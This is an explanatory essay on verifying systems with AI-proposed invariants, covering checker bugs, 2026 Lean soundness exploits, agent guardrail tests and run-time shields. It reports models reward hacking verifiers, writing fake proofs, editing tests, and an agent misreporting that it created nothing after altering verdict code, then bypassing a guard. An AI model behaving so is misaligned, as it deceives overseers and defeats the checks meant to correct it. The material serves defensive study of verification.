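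That reasoning works better for a person who verifies one carefully written program than for a loop that keeps trying candidates until one passes. If a checker wrongly accepts one false candidate in 10,000, and these errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 1,000 false candidates is almost 10%. The chance may be higher if the proposer learns from what the checker accepts.

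## Can a proposer rewarded for passing exploit errors in the checker?

Suppose the counter starts at 0 instead of 3. It then reaches 700 after 100 steps, so it is unsafe and has no safety invariant. A sound checker would reject every candidate. But if a bug makes the checker accept one, the loop stops and reports that the counter is safe.

### Many tries at a rare bug

Let p be the chance that the checker accepts a given wrong candidate, and n the number of wrong candidates it receives. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance is

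1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is roughly 1 − e^(−pn) when p is small.

If each candidate independently has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a false proof, the chance of at least one false proof is 0.1% after a thousand candidates, 9.5% after 100,000, and 63% after a million.

On a safe system, the proposer may find a real invariant early and end the search. If the checker wrongly accepts a candidate there, the proof is invalid, but its conclusion that the system is safe is still true. On an unsafe system, every acceptance is an error and leads to a false conclusion. Suppose the loop runs on 1,000 systems, ten of them unsafe, with up to a million candidates for each and a checker that wrongly accepts one invalid candidate in a million. Even if the loop quickly finds valid invariants for all 990 safe systems, it will also report about six of the ten unsafe ones as safe.

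Real errors are not independent, because a deterministic checker always gives the same answer to the same query and its bugs depend on particular features of the input. Z3's wrong answers about finite sets can't affect a proposer that writes only about integers, but a proposer that uses sets may run into them within a few tries. The relevant error rate is therefore the rate on the formulas the proposer writes, and training can change which formulas it writes.

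### Why training can be worse than guessing

A proposer that guesses at random has the same small chance of exploiting an error in the checker on every try. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a common way to train language models on mathematics and code, a program checks each answer, and training makes the accepted answers more likely. If the odds that a model writes a certain kind of false proof that the checker accepts start at one to a million and double with each round of training, they are about even after 20 rounds.

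In actual training, the model has to produce the false proof at least once before training can reinforce it, and a one-in-a-million trick may never come up. Training also reinforces valid proofs, so a trick has the clearest advantage on tasks for which the model has no valid proof, such as proving an unsafe system safe.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment in which the checker accepts some wrong answers. The prompt contains a table that maps each of the digits 1 and 2 to a pair of digits, followed by six digits to convert. The correct answer has twelve digits, but the checker compares only the last two. Of the 4,096 possible answers, 1,024 pass and one is correct. All 1,024 earn the same reward, so the model gets no extra reward for converting the first five digits correctly.

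A model is reward hacking when it earns its reward without doing the intended task. A trick that works once can often be reused. In a proof assistant, for example, a proof of "false" can be used to prove any other statement, because anything follows from a contradiction. A random proposer that finds such a proof produces one false result, but a trained one can reuse the proof in every later task.

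*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero, which had more of this training, exploited the evaluation substantially more often. One pair of models is limited evidence, but the result is what we would expect from the argument above.

### Models that change the question

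In most known cases, the model changes what the checker has to prove, often by adding an assumption, rather than exploiting an error in the checker's logic. Program verifiers let a programmer assume a fact and prove it later. If the program assumes "false", every later obligation holds trivially. Quokka's first query guards against this, but a verifier that accepts assumptions without proof has no such check.

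Philipp cites three examples. The model in AlphaVerus, a system that writes verified Rust programs, learned to exploit the verifier by assuming "false". In AutoVerus, a similar system, a filter rejected 12% of the proof candidates as unsafe. A coding agent in industry suppressed failing proof obligations by adding an assumption, then reported success.

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) shows how such a gap affects training. The model writes proofs in Lean, a proof assistant. The training program checked that Lean accepted each file and that the target theorem was unchanged, but it let the model edit the definitions and commands around the theorem. The model learned to write fake proofs. At step 100, 1,003 of 1,024 outputs (97.9%) passed Lean's basic check. The developers then repaired the reward and resumed training from step 80. At step 96 of the new run, only 715 outputs (69.8%) passed the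 same check, but more of them were valid proofs, so the worse model had the higher pass rate.

A model can also earn the reward without doing the intended work, even when the verifier's verdict is right. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the model had to write Dafny programs that meet a formal contract. Some tasks came with a helper function that already contained the answer, and the model returned that function's result. This met the contract, so Dafny correctly accepted it, but the model had not written the algorithm. The reward also gave partial credit for files that compiled but did not verify, and the model drifted towards templates that only compiled.

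Other checkers test an answer on a few examples instead of proving it. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists coding models that overwrote unit tests, deleted assertions or ended a program early to get a passing score. It also examines whether models that have to find a general rule from labelled examples do so or take shortcuts that fit only the examples. A proposer could try the same kind of shortcut on the counter with a condition that lists the sampled states. A sound invariant checker would reject the list unless it happened to be inductive.

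### False proofs in Lean

Lean's kernel is a much harder target than a training script, but in the summer of 2026 people using AI models found several ways to make it accept false statements. The best-known example is a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Ramana Kumar produced with AI assistance and published on 25 July. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive integer and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The kernel accepted the disproof although it wasn't valid.

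Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the case in a postmortem, which skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length. When the kernel processed certain nested data types, it dropped one part of the definition without checking it. An ill-formed expression in that part could lead to a proof of "false". Lean's front end, which processes what people type, does check that part, so the exploit had to send the definition straight to the kernel. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false" and reported it. The developers pushed a fix an hour later.

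The disproof also passed comparator, Lean's strictest official procedure for checking proofs from untrusted sources. The user writes the theorem in a trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it, and runs it through the kernel again outside the sandbox. It also confirms that the theorem matches the trusted file and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. Because comparator relies on the kernel to check the proof, it can accept a false proof if the kernel has a bug.

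A second checker, Chris Bailey's nanoda, written in Rust, should have caught the error because it doesn't have the kernel's bug. But an outdated version accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug of its own. It wrongly accepted the expression that the official kernel never inspected. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and a fix had come out a week before Gopinathan's report. According to de Moura, Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested instead that models had recently become strong enough to find such a bug.

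If two checkers have independent one-in-a-million error rates, the one-in-10¹² chance that both accept a random wrong candidate tells us little about whether both would accept a proof constructed to trigger a bug in each. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) makes the same point and urges users who may face malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

### Other Lean bugs of 2026

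The Collatz case was one of several:

| Date of fix or report | Location of the error | Role of AI | Did other defences catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | treatment of variables in the kernel | Patrick Hulin found it with GPT-5.6 Sol | yes, comparator |
| 28 July | nested data types in the kernel | helped Kumar produce the disproof | not comparator alone; current nanoda did |
| 21 August | the kernel's test for propositions | OpenAI's internal models wrote an exploit | not nanoda |
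| 21 August | the kernel's memory of earlier comparisons | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found it with internal models | yes, nanoda |
| 9 September | compiled code outside the kernel | Trail of Bits found it while testing GPT-5.6 for code review | yes, the list of axioms |

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) plays down Hulin's bug because an attacker could exploit it only by running a program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already make Lean accept a bad proof in cruder ways. After the Collatz case, the developers searched the kernel for similar faults. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists five definite soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five affected people who used comparator without another checker.

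The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) covers both bugs from 21 August. Selsam's bug shows how a harmless-looking shortcut can make a checker unsound. The kernel often has to test whether two expressions are equal. The test never treats different expressions as equal, but it is incomplete, so it may confirm that A = B and B = C and still fail to confirm that A = C. To save time, the kernel stored earlier results and combined them to conclude that A = C. This conclusion was true, but the result of the same test now depended on which comparisons the kernel had already made, and a proof could exploit this to make two parts of a definition disagree. An OpenAI agent wrote two different exploits. The checker nanoda rejected both, although it accepted the false proof based on the other August bug.

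*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), published by the security company Trail of Bits, describes the September case. For one extreme input, a text operation gave a different result in compiled code than in its logical definition, and this contradiction was enough to "prove" the theorem. The flaw was outside the kernel. Lean lets a proof rely on compiled code but records this as an extra axiom, so a user who listed the proof's axioms would have seen that axiom. The developers fixed the memory fault about three hours after the report and the remaining mismatch within five days.

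Lean is not the only proof assistant with such bugs. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* counts 83 reports labelled as proofs of "false" in Agda's public records, nine of them still open. A commenter on the essay replies that proof assistants are still much closer to withstanding an adversary than other systems are, and that Lean's weaknesses come from a lack of effort rather than a fundamental difficulty.

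Since the Collatz case, Lean's developers have promised to invest in testing and in more independent checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of proof checkers, ranks each checker primarily by how many invalid proofs it accepts.

### Would anyone notice?

In the cases above, people found the bugs by looking for them, sometimes with a model's help. None is a confirmed case of a model discovering a kernel bug during training because it was rewarded for passing. Kumar published his disproof partly to promote his company, which uses Candle, a checker that has been proved correct. Anyone who reviewed the file, including Anthropic's model Claude, could see that the disproof was a cheat.

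*can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* records a $256 bet on whether a less obvious case will follow. Max, who works in formal methods and security, bets that within a year somebody will publish an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, gets attention from at least two experienced Lean programmers, and takes at least 48 hours to expose as flawed. Thomas, who writes and reviews programs that extend Lean, bets against it.

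Both expect more soundness bugs and more cheating by models. Max argues that AI companies have strong reasons to train models on Lean, that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat, and that models are getting better at hiding it. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its researchers looked for all the bugs they reported, or whether a model found some of them while hacking its reward.

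Thomas's case depends on there being many ways to inspect a suspicious proof. A proof that passes comparator exists as a plain data file, which experts can load and examine without running the attacker's code. An exploit that gets past the kernel may still behave oddly elsewhere. For example, Lean's front end rejects the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof when it is written back out as ordinary source code. Thomas worries more about large proofs, since a model can hide a small exploit in millions of lines.

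His argument depends on someone being suspicious. Experts quickly examine a claimed disproof of a famous conjecture, but nobody may examine an invariant for one component of a large system, and in an automated loop people may never read it at all.

### An attack on the whole process

Philipp's system for certifying solver answers assumes that the AI agents that build it may try to cheat. To test this, Philipp first told agents to attack the system and deceive a reviewing agent, but the models' safety guardrails blocked the attempt. One agent had already changed the code that prints verdicts but reported that it had created nothing. Philipp then switched to a fixed catalogue of planted faults and ran each one through the system's real defences.

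| Planted fault | Number | Passed before repairs |
|---|---|---|
| False proof certificate | 5 | 0 |
| Error in the translation to solver queries | 39 | 0 |
| Change to a protected specification | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden assumption | 4 | 2 |
| Test that can't fail | 7 | 7 |
| Change to the code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 |

The checkers and the translation validator rejected all 44 faults aimed at them, but the tools that enforce the rules of the process let through 14 of 17. Some of these tools monitored only certain ways of changing a file or searched only certain kinds of text. No tool checked for empty tests, and the agents were told to run the translation validator but nothing enforced this.

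After repairs, the defences stopped every fault in the catalogue. But Philipp had written the repairs for those faults, so this result doesn't show how the system would handle new ones. The guards also ran under the same user account as the agents. When a guard blocked one agent from deleting something during a legitimate clean-up, the agent tried another command that the guard didn't cover. A separate permission system stopped it. The agent wasn't trying to deceive anyone, which suggests that agents can find gaps in such rules just by persisting with a task.

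### Four defences compared

| Defence | What it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the system and the property before the search | changes to the question | bugs in the checker |
| Accept only formulas in a small grammar | hidden commands, assumptions and unusual features | bugs in the features the grammar allows |
| Use different checkers | errors that only one of them makes | shared errors, or a proof that triggers one in each |
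| Enforce the rules outside the proposer's reach | edits to specifications, tests and verdicts | bugs in the checker or the sandbox |

In the invariant loop, the user supplies the system and the property, and the proposer supplies only the condition I, so it has less opportunity to change the question than a model that writes whole proof files. Rute (2025) showed in *A better Lean checker* that a Lean file can redefine the plus sign so that "1 + 0 = 0" becomes provable, and that the standard tools do not flag this. Comparator therefore takes the statement from a trusted file. The official guidance in the Lean Language Reference, *Validating a Lean Proof*, classes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. The system under test needs the same protection. In one example from *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, an early version of Google's Gemini had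 to write tests for a sorting program that contained a deliberate error. It corrected the program first and then reported that the tests passed.

Quokka inserts the model's candidate into a C program, where evaluating a condition can change the program's variables. If the candidate is "x = 3", with a single equals sign, it sets x to 3 instead of testing whether x equals 3, and C treats the result as true. The counter would go back to 3 on every pass and never reach 700, even if it had started at 0. The verifier could then correctly return "proved" for both queries, but the proofs would apply to the altered program, not the original. Wei and colleagues therefore reject candidates that contain assignments or the operators ++ and −−.

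Their filter is a list of forbidden forms, which may be incomplete. For instance, function calls can also change variables, but Wei and colleagues don't mention them among the forms they reject. A grammar instead lists what is allowed, for example comparisons of sums and remainders, joined by "and", "or" and "not". A candidate then can't contain a command or an assumption, and it uses only a small part of the solver. If the grammar also restricts the length of formulas, it limits how many different candidates the proposer can try. With 10,000 possible candidates and a one-in-a-million chance of error on each, the chance of any false acceptance is at most 1%, whether or not the errors are independent. However, the grammar may exclude every valid invariant, as intervals do for the counter.

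**Using different checkers.** A second checker helps most when it was written independently of the first. lean4lean, another checker for Lean, had the Collatz bug too, because it copied the official kernel's treatment of these data types. Lean's package page for comparator describes an option to run additional kernels, which would have stopped the Collatz disproof if the user had an up-to-date nanoda.

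Philipp proposes to put the guards out of the agents' reach by moving them out of the agents' account, using a sandbox and cryptographic signatures from outside. A sandbox can have bugs too. The same package page mentions a vulnerability in the sandbox that comparator uses, and an extra layer of protection against it. An invariant proposer needs less of this protection than a coding agent, because it can run on a separate machine that sends back only a formula.

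Developers can also look for errors in the checker before they train a model against it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) does this with fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs to provoke mistakes. A checker for code may run only the visible tests, or accept printed output as evidence that a program works. Finding such a fault before training takes less work than removing the habit of exploiting it from a trained model. It also helps to keep one checker out of training and use it only on final results. The proposer never receives that checker's verdicts, so it can't learn from them how to exploit it, but it may still learn to exploit any bug that this checker shares with the one that supplied the reward.

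## What does an accepted invariant say about the running system?

A checker examines only a model of the system, made up of formulas for the initial states, the steps and the bad states. Even if the checker has no bugs, its proof applies to the running system only if the model matches that system, the safety property expresses what its author meant, and the assumptions behind both hold in use.

The condition "x leaves remainder 3 on division by 7" proves that the counter x never equals 700. But if x is the pressure in a boiler that bursts at 700 or above, the boiler still bursts when x goes from 696 to 703. The proof is correct, but the safety property should have been "x stays below 700". The proof also assumes that the counter starts at 3. If an operator restarts it at 0, it does reach 700.

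### A counter that wraps round

In the model, x is an integer of any size. A real program might store it in a 32-bit unsigned variable, which can hold integers from 0 to 2³² − 1. When a sum is larger than that, the processor subtracts 2³², so x wraps around to a small number.

Since 2³² leaves remainder 4 when divided by 7, each wrap changes the counter's remainder. The remainder starts at 3, becomes 6, 2, 5, 1 and 4 over the first five wraps, and is 0 after the sixth. The counter then goes through 0, 7, 14 and so on, up to 700.

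To find the number of steps n, one has to solve

7n ≡ 697 (mod 2³²).

The inverse of 7 modulo 2³² is 3,067,833,783, because 7 × 3,067,833,783 = 5 · 2³² + 1. Multiplying 697 by this inverse and reducing modulo 2³² gives n = 3,681,400,639. After n steps, a counter that never wrapped would hold 3 + 7n = 25,769,804,476, which equals 6 · 2³² + 700, so the 32-bit counter holds 700. At a billion steps per second, this takes under four seconds.

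The proof over the integers is still correct, but it applies to a different system. With the right step relation, a sound checker would have rejected the candidate, because 4,294,967,295 leaves remainder 3 but the next value, 6, does not.

With a 64-bit variable, the counter reaches 700 only after about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ steps, which takes more than 400 years at the same speed. A programmer could reasonably keep the integer model, but the proof then depends on the assumption that nobody will run the counter that long.

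### Two faults around a proved program

lean-zip is a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote in Lean and proved correct. One of its main theorems is that for any data smaller than one gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing returns the original. A pair of functions that left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so it can't be the whole specification. Other lean-zip proofs cover the compression format itself.

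*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip in April 2026. The tester first removed the theorems and documentation, in case Claude, the testing agent, gave up early on code it knew was verified. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of 105,823,818 runs. It found no memory errors in the Lean application code but found two faults elsewhere.

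One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. The header of a 156-byte file can list a data size of several exabytes. lean-zip used that size without checking it, tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. The ordinary unzip program first compares the listed size with the size of the file. Nobody had stated any property of lean-zip's archive reader, so no proof covered it.

The other fault was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for compiled Lean programs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, a sum it calculates in 64 bits. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reads data from the file into a 23-byte space and overwrites the memory after it. This is the same kind of wrap-around as the counter's, and it occurs in code that every Lean proof about a running program assumes to be correct. The fault affected every version of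 Lean 4 up to that time.

The result is still evidence in favour of the proofs. The essay compares it with a 2011 study of CompCert, a C compiler with verified optimisation stages, in which testers found bugs in the unverified front end but none in those stages. Attackers will look for the parts that no theorem covers, so anyone who relies on the proof should look for them too.

### What one theorem about a library covers

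One way to remove the compiler from the trusted base is to prove properties of the compiled program. A statically linked program contains all the library code it needs, so the proof can cover that code too.

Anthropic and the company Theorem did this on a large scale in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The properties came from existing fuzz tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz project. A fuzz test is a small program that passes arbitrary input to some of a library's functions and fails if they crash. Claude wrote a formal proof that the test can never fail, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked the proof.

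According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorem for each of the 239 test programs is that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Input | everything under 64 MB | longer inputs |
| Code | what the test program runs, compiled for RISC-V processors | other functions, and versions compiled for other processors |
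| Failures | crashes, memory errors, failed assertions | wrong results that no assertion catches |
| Surroundings | one thread, a fixed amount of memory, a model of Linux | several threads, and any difference between the model and the real Linux or processor |

Within these limits, the theorem is far stronger than any test. A fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs under 64 MB, because the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

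Claude had to repair some libraries before it could prove anything about them, so the theorems apply to the repaired versions and not to older copies still in use. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, and prepared fixes for them. It also reports that the proofs are about 180 million lines long. Rocq checks the proofs, but somebody has to read the properties and the models of Linux and the processor.

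Most desktop computers and many servers have x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V ones. On 30 October, Leip (2026) announced a machine-checked proof about the complete run of a compiled x86 program under Linux (*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Leip argues that working on the compiled program makes the trusted base much smaller, and that the same method can cover programs from many languages and compilers.

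### Who checks the specification?

"The program doesn't crash" is an unusually easy property to agree on. Most programs have a purpose, and somebody has to express it as a formula. For a sorting program, "the output is in order" isn't enough, because a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that AI will make formal verification cheap enough for ordinary software. He would prefer AI-generated code with a proof of correctness to handwritten code. But a proof checker that rejects every invalid proof can still accept a valid proof for a specification that doesn't match what a person wanted.

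In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a language model translate the code of a software kit into Lean, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, think this is an excellent way to find bugs but doesn't establish whether the code is correct. When a language model writes the code's formal model and the properties as well as the proofs, it can prove something true about a program that differs from the real one. They think the hard part of verification is now choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions.

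A user can't learn what those choices were from the label "formally verified". Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but complains that people mean many different things by the phrase. The Ethereum Foundation examined one such claim about SP1 Hypercube, Succinct's system for producing cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The verification had established strong properties for parts of the system, but it had known limitations, and reviewers later found further gaps that nobody had listed.

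In the system for certifying solver answers described earlier, Philipp attaches a trust manifest to every result. The manifest lists each unproved assumption, each trusted parser and each tool whose output nothing checks, with a reason for each. A separate program compares the manifest with the code and reports an error if the code skips a proof step that the manifest doesn't mention. Philipp points out that the guards that stop agents from changing an approved specification protect only its integrity, since people can approve a specification that is wrong.

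### Proving safety for a set of disturbances

When the system's next state is uncertain, the step relation can allow every next state that might occur. The invariant must then hold in all of them.

Suppose the counter sometimes adds 8 instead of 7. If this fault can happen any number of times, the counter is unsafe, because four faulty steps and 95 normal ones add 32 + 665 = 697, which takes it from 3 to 700. The counter is safe if the fault can happen at most three times. Let e be the number of faults so far. The invariant is "x leaves remainder 3 + e on division by 7, and e is at most 3". The possible remainders are therefore 3, 4, 5 and 6, so x can't be 700, which leaves remainder 0.

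To model a physical system, one adds an unknown disturbance d of size at most δ to the equation, so that ẋ = f(x) + d. The invariant in the certificate worked out by hand earlier is the disc of radius 1, with B = 1 − x₁² − x₂². Without the disturbance, B rises at a rate of at least 3/10 on the edge of the disc. The disturbance can lower that rate by at most 2δ. If δ is below 0.15, the rate stays positive and the same certificate proves safety, whatever direction the disturbance takes and however it varies.

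A larger set of disturbances gives a stronger guarantee, but if the set is too large, no invariant exists. Choosing the set is manageable for a pendulum or a car, and much harder for the world around an advanced AI system. The choice usually depends on measurements. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, assume that one can estimate tight bounds on the disturbance by fitting normal distributions while the system runs. But a normal distribution has no largest value. If the disturbance in one direction follows a normal distribution and the bound is three standard deviations, the disturbance exceeds the bound about 0.27% of the time, or about once every four seconds for a controller that acts 100 times a second.

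### Proving a bound on the probability

Some failures are very unlikely but can't be ruled out. For example, if a network can lose any packet, we can't prove that a transmission always succeeds, but we can still prove that it rarely fails. In *Probabilistic Program Verification via Inductive Synthesis of Inductive Invariants*, Batz, Chen and colleagues (2022) find such proofs with a counterexample-guided loop.

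In the main example, a program sends 8 million packets, and the network loses each one with probability 0.1%. The program resends each lost packet, and the transmission fails after ten losses in a row. The state consists of the number of packets sent so far (`sent`) and the current number of consecutive losses (`fail`).

The invariant is no longer a condition that is true or false. It is a function I that gives each state a number, which is never negative. To prove that the probability of failure is at most λ, this function has to meet three obligations:

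1. At the start, I is at most λ.
2. In every state where the transmission is still running, I is at least as large as its average value after the next attempt: I(sent, fail) ≥ 0.999 · I(sent + 1, 0) + 0.001 · I(sent, fail + 1).
3. In every state where the transmission has failed, I is at least 1.

Because of the second obligation, the average value of I over all possible runs never rises, so it never exceeds λ. I is at least 1 on every failed run and at least 0 on the others, so the share of failed runs is at most λ.

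The proposer starts with the template α · sent + β · fail + γ for the running states and has to choose the three coefficients. It first sets all three to 0. The checker returns the state with 7,999,999 packets sent and nine losses in a row, where the next attempt fails with probability 0.001 but the candidate's value is 0. This gives a linear constraint on the coefficients. After six such constraints, the loop finds a function that proves the transmission fails with probability at most 0.9.

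That is a very weak result, and the template can't even prove 0.8. Batz and colleagues' tool therefore divides the states into cases automatically and uses a different linear formula in each. With a separate case for each value of `fail`, a much better function fits:

I(sent, fail) = 10^(−3(10 − fail)) + (7,999,999 − sent) · 10⁻³⁰.

The first term, A, is the probability of losing the current packet ten times, and the second, R, covers all later packets. A successful attempt leaves a total of R, and a lost one multiplies A by 1,000 and leaves R unchanged. The average is 0.999R + 0.001(1,000A + R) = A + R, so the second obligation holds. If the loss is the tenth in a row, the transmission has failed and I is 1, which is no more than 1,000A + R. At the start, the function equals 8 × 10⁻²⁴.

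This bound is correct for the model, in which packet losses are independent. Real networks often lose packets in bursts. If a router goes down for long enough, all ten attempts fail. Even if this happens in only one transmission in a million, the real probability of failure is more than 10¹⁷ times the proved bound.

### Checking the invariant while the system runs

Disturbance sets and probabilities make the model more conservative, but the model can still be wrong. A run-time monitor checks whether the actual state satisfies the invariant while the system runs.

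An invariant can help in monitoring a running system even when the model behind its proof is wrong. For the 32-bit counter, a monitor that tests whether x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 raises an alarm at step 613,566,757, when the first wrap takes x to 6. A monitor that tests only the safety property, "x is not 700", raises an alarm about three billion steps later, when x has already reached 700.

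The monitor needs an accurate reading of the state, and some invariants depend on state that is hard to read. The MongoDB invariant that IC3Syn found relates the member lists of several servers, and no single server has all of them at the same moment. An alarm is also useless unless the system can then do something safe. A program can often stop, but an aircraft in flight can't, so it needs a second controller that can take over from any state in which the alarm might sound. Somebody has to prove that this controller keeps the system safe.

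### A shield for a neural controller

This combination of a monitor and a fallback controller is called a shield. In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields for reinforcement learning in systems with finitely many states and actions. In 2019, Zhu and colleagues presented a method that handles continuous states and actions and finds the shield with a counterexample-guided loop.

They start with a trained neural network that controls, for instance, a pendulum balancing upright. The state is the pendulum's angle η and its angular velocity ω. Verifying the network over unlimited time was too hard for the tools of 2019, so the method verifies a simpler program instead:

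1. **Imitate the network.** The program has a fixed form, here θ₁η + θ₂ω, with two unknown numbers. A random search runs the program in simulation and adjusts the numbers so that its actions resemble the network's and the pendulum doesn't fall. One result is −12.05η − 5.87ω.
2. **Look for an invariant.** A sum-of-squares solver searches for a polynomial E that is positive in all unsafe states, is at most 0 in all initial states, and never increases from one step to the next under the simple program. The invariant is E ≤ 0.
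3. **Shrink the task if this fails.** The method picks one initial state, halves the region around it and goes back to the first step. A program that works only near that state is easier to find and prove.
4. **Cover the rest.** Z3 looks for an initial state that no invariant found so far contains. This state is the counterexample, and the search starts again from there. When no such state remains, the method combines the programs into one, with the invariants deciding which program acts.

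While the system runs, the shield predicts the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state satisfies the invariant, the network acts. If not, the simple program acts instead, which has been proved to keep the state within the invariant. Either way the next state satisfies the invariant, so by induction the system never becomes unsafe. Like a proposer of invariants, the network itself remains unverified, and the shield checks each action it proposes.

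The search may never finish, because the regions in the third step can keep shrinking forever, but it succeeded on all 15 systems tested. Zhu and colleagues simulated each system 1,000 times, for 5,000 steps each time. On seven systems the network made no unsafe move even without a shield. The table shows six of the other eight.

| System | Variables | Failures without the shield | Times the shield acted, in 5 million steps | Extra running time |
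|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6.4% |
| Pendulum, 23° limit | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.7% |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.7% |
| Eight cars in a line | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% |

The shield prevented every failure, and it intervened in fewer than one step in 2,000 on every system except the oscillator. The simple program could have controlled the systems alone, but less well. It took an average of 1,913 steps to steady the pole on the cart, compared with 681 for the network with its shield.

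The degree of the invariant affects how often the shield intervenes and how much running time it adds. For the self-driving car, Zhu and colleagues found no invariant of degree 2 within two hours. Raising the degree from 4 to 8 reduced the number of interventions by about 4%, but increased the extra running time from 7% to 27%, because the shield evaluates the polynomial at every step.

Later methods can supply better parts for a shield. The neural control barrier functions that Vertovec and colleagues verified in 2025 can replace the polynomial, and the shield then chooses the permitted action closest to the network's proposed action. LLM2Cert, from 2026, often produces a controller along with its certificate, which gives a shield both a fallback controller and the region where that controller works.

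### What a shield still takes for granted

The shield uses a model to predict the next state, so its prediction can again differ from what the machine does. Zhu and colleagues use Euler's method, which estimates the change in state as the current rate of change times the length of the step. They acknowledge that this can be inaccurate for strongly nonlinear systems. The safety proof also uses this approximation in place of the real motion, which can introduce errors separate from any rounding errors in the verifier.

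An error in the shield's prediction can break the guarantee. Suppose a system follows ẋ = x + u, the invariant is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and the fallback controller sets u = −2x, which pushes x back towards 0. At x = 0.99009, the network outputs u = 0. With steps of 0.01 seconds, Euler's method predicts 0.99009 × 1.01 ≈ 0.99999, so the shield accepts the action. But the true next state is 0.99009 × e^0.01 ≈ 1.00004, which is outside the invariant, where the fallback was not proved safe.

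The fix is to treat the prediction error as another disturbance. If the shield accepts an action only when the predicted state is at least 0.0001 inside the boundary, an error of this size cannot put the actual state outside it. This again requires a proven limit on the error, as well as sensors accurate enough for such a small margin and a computer that always finishes the check before the next step.

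The surroundings can change too. When Zhu and colleagues made the pendulum 0.3 kg heavier, a network trained on the lighter one failed in 77 of 1,000 runs, and the old shield's proof no longer applied. The method produced a new shield that prevented all the failures. This took 581 seconds, compared with at least 1,500 seconds to train the network. But someone had to know that the pendulum had become heavier before the method could produce the new shield.

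## Could the method support safety guarantees for advanced AI systems?

A shield can protect a pendulum because two numbers describe its state and a simple formula defines when it has fallen. An AI system that answers questions, writes software and makes payments has no such short description. Developers can still apply the method in three ways: they can try to prove a property of the neural network itself, verify the software and controllers that the AI writes, or check each important action the AI proposes against a fixed policy.

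| | The network itself | Software and controllers the AI writes | Actions the AI proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | the text so far | the variables of the program or of the machine it controls | whatever the policy covers, such as balances and permissions |
| Step | the network or a user adds a word | one instruction, or the machine's motion | an accepted action, or an outside event |
| Bad state | a text with, say, working instructions for a weapon | a crash, a memory error, a collision | an overspent budget, a leaked file |
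| Checker | a verifier for neural networks | an SMT solver or a proof assistant | a gate that accepts or rejects each action beforehand |

Checking single actions still requires an invariant. Suppose an agent may spend £1,000 in total. A limit of £100 per payment doesn't enforce this, because eleven payments of £100 come to £1,100. The invariant is that the total stays at or below £1,000, so the gate must add each payment to the total before accepting it. It must also count commitments. If an agent has spent £900 and signs up for a service at £200 a month, the next bill breaks the limit even if the agent does nothing more. And if two agents share the budget, with £950 already spent, and both propose a £40 payment at the same moment, a gate that checks each payment against the old total accepts both, and the total rises to £1,030.

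### The case for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in that model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. For a safety invariant, the world model supplies the initial states and the steps, and the specification supplies the bad states. The AI can remain an untrusted black box, regardless of how it was trained.

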